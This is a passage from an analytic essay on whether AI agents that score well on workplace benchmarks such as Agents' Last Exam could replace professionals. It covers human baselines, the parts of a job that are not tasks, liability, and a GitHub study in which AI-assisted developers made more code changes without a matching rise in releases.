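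Agents' Last Exam gives an agent five hours, but some of its tasks would take a person days. If professionals were tested under the same limit, the results would mainly show that software works faster. Letting them take as long as they normally would is a better test of whether agents could replace their work. At GDPval's average cost of $361 per task, having a professional attempt each of the 122 public tasks once would cost about $44,000. The actual cost would probably be much higher because many of the tasks are longer than GDPval's.

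Barres and colleagues put 54 professionals in the agent's place. Those without an AI assistant fully passed only 6.2% of their workdays. On the tasks where the researchers compared agents with professionals, the average agent scored 26 percentage points higher on technical checks but only one point higher on discretion and fairness, and that one-point gap could easily be chance.

The comparison favors the agents, however. The professionals had to learn about an unfamiliar company while a clock ran at eight times normal speed, whereas each agent turn took the same simulated time however much the agent read. The professionals gave reasons for missing 286 checks, and for 204 they said they would, or probably would, have met the same requirement in their own job. The study therefore gives a minimum for human performance, and an experienced employee would probably do much better.

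### The parts of a job that aren't tasks

Even if an agent could complete every task reliably, it might not be able to do the whole job. Barres and colleagues quote the economist Luis Garicano's remark that "the task is not the job". An employer hires someone for a bundle of tasks, and part of the work is deciding which tasks need doing.

Gathering context is one example. A client may ask in writing for a pricing analysis when their real concern is keeping a difficult business partner, and the consultant has to discover in conversation that the question itself was wrong. A benchmark task can leave out information the agent needs, but its author still decides what is missing and where the agent can find it.

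Working with clients also takes time. The professionals Vidgen and colleagues surveyed spent only 47% of their time on core work. If agents did all the core work instantly and everything else took as long per project as before, a professional could handle at most about 1.9 times as many projects. The gain could be larger if agents also handled routine messages, or smaller if reviewing the agents' work took much time.

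*CoworkerBench* tests some of this work because its simulated colleagues have their own goals and can refuse requests. But each test covers one day in a small organization, and an agent never has to regain the trust of a client it disappointed last month. The simulated colleagues may also be more patient than real people.

Responsibility differs because it depends on more than skill. When an engineer approves a design, the client knows whom to hold accountable if it fails. An agent can't lose a license or pay damages, so a person or company has to accept the risk. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia confirmed that companies remain liable for what their chatbots tell people, according to an American Bar Association article cited by Rabanser and colleagues. An employer who accepts that liability has a reason to keep paying for reviews even if errors become rare, unless insurance or a strong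 record makes the risk acceptable.

### What would a high score imply?

Sun and colleagues expect agents that master their benchmark to be ready for industrial use. Their expectation is partly justified, because an agent that completed nearly all the tasks would have overcome many of the failures that now make agents unsuitable for such work.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but argue that people and organizations will set the pace of AI's effects. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but new drugs still have to go through clinical trials that take years. Kapoor and colleagues don't treat such delays as permanent, and they want researchers to study, for instance, how to make drug testing faster and which regulations need to change.

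They also see a "growing chasm" between tasks with easily checked results and open-ended work. In their early tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that leading agents produced. The admission rules for Agents' Last Exam favor checkable work, so an agent might score very high on it and still do much worse on work where nobody can write the expected answer in advance.

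The two positions are partly compatible, since agents could be ready before companies are. The main disagreement is over how much evidence of readiness a high score provides. A score near 100% on private tasks, repeated over several runs, would be strong evidence that agents could do the kinds of tasks in the benchmark. It would still provide little evidence about rare, serious errors or the parts of a job that the tasks exclude.

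### From written code to released software

Software development offers the best evidence of what happens when capable agents enter ordinary work. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier. Adopters of all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work on their own, made 180% more code changes, but they worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases, which are finished versions that people can use.

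Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human work later in the process, such as reviewing code and managing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, so extra code is a poor substitute for the human work that follows it.

A simple version of their model has one stage of writing code and one of human review, with equal weight. If both start at 1 and the amount of code rises to *x* while human effort stays the same, output is:

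(0.5 × *x*⁻³ + 0.5)^(−1/3)

Doubling the amount of code raises output by 21%, tripling it raises output by 24%, and even unlimited code would raise output by only 26%. The equal weights are illustrative, but the example shows why much faster coding may have little effect on releases unless the later stages also change.

The study is observational, so developers may have adopted the tools just as they became busier, although the researchers checked for this in several ways. It mostly covers public projects and excludes much of the software that companies build for internal use. A count of releases is a poor measure of their quality. Since the paper came out in May 2026, it doesn't cover the models that now lead the benchmarks.

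Other results vary widely. Demirer and colleagues cite a 2025 randomized trial in which AI tools made experienced developers 19% slower, and studies that found gains of 35–40%. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes a study that estimated a gain of 3.6% by the end of 2024. Less experienced programmers used AI for more of their code, but only experienced ones became more productive. One likely reason is that experienced programmers are better at spotting bad code, which would fit the review-cost calculation.

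The gap between coding and releases fits the argument that organizations set the pace, but it doesn't prove it. Review may take so long because companies haven't changed their procedures, or because agents still make too many mistakes for their work to go unchecked. In the second case, more reliable agents would remove much of the delay even if companies changed little else. Demirer and colleagues also expect the constraint to depend partly on whether future tools write code that needs less review.

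More reliable agents wouldn't remove every constraint. The researchers also examined four large app marketplaces and found that new apps had become more common in most of them since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't increased in any. The extra apps may have been poor, or people may not have found them yet. The data can't show which, but if the problem is finding users, better code won't solve it.
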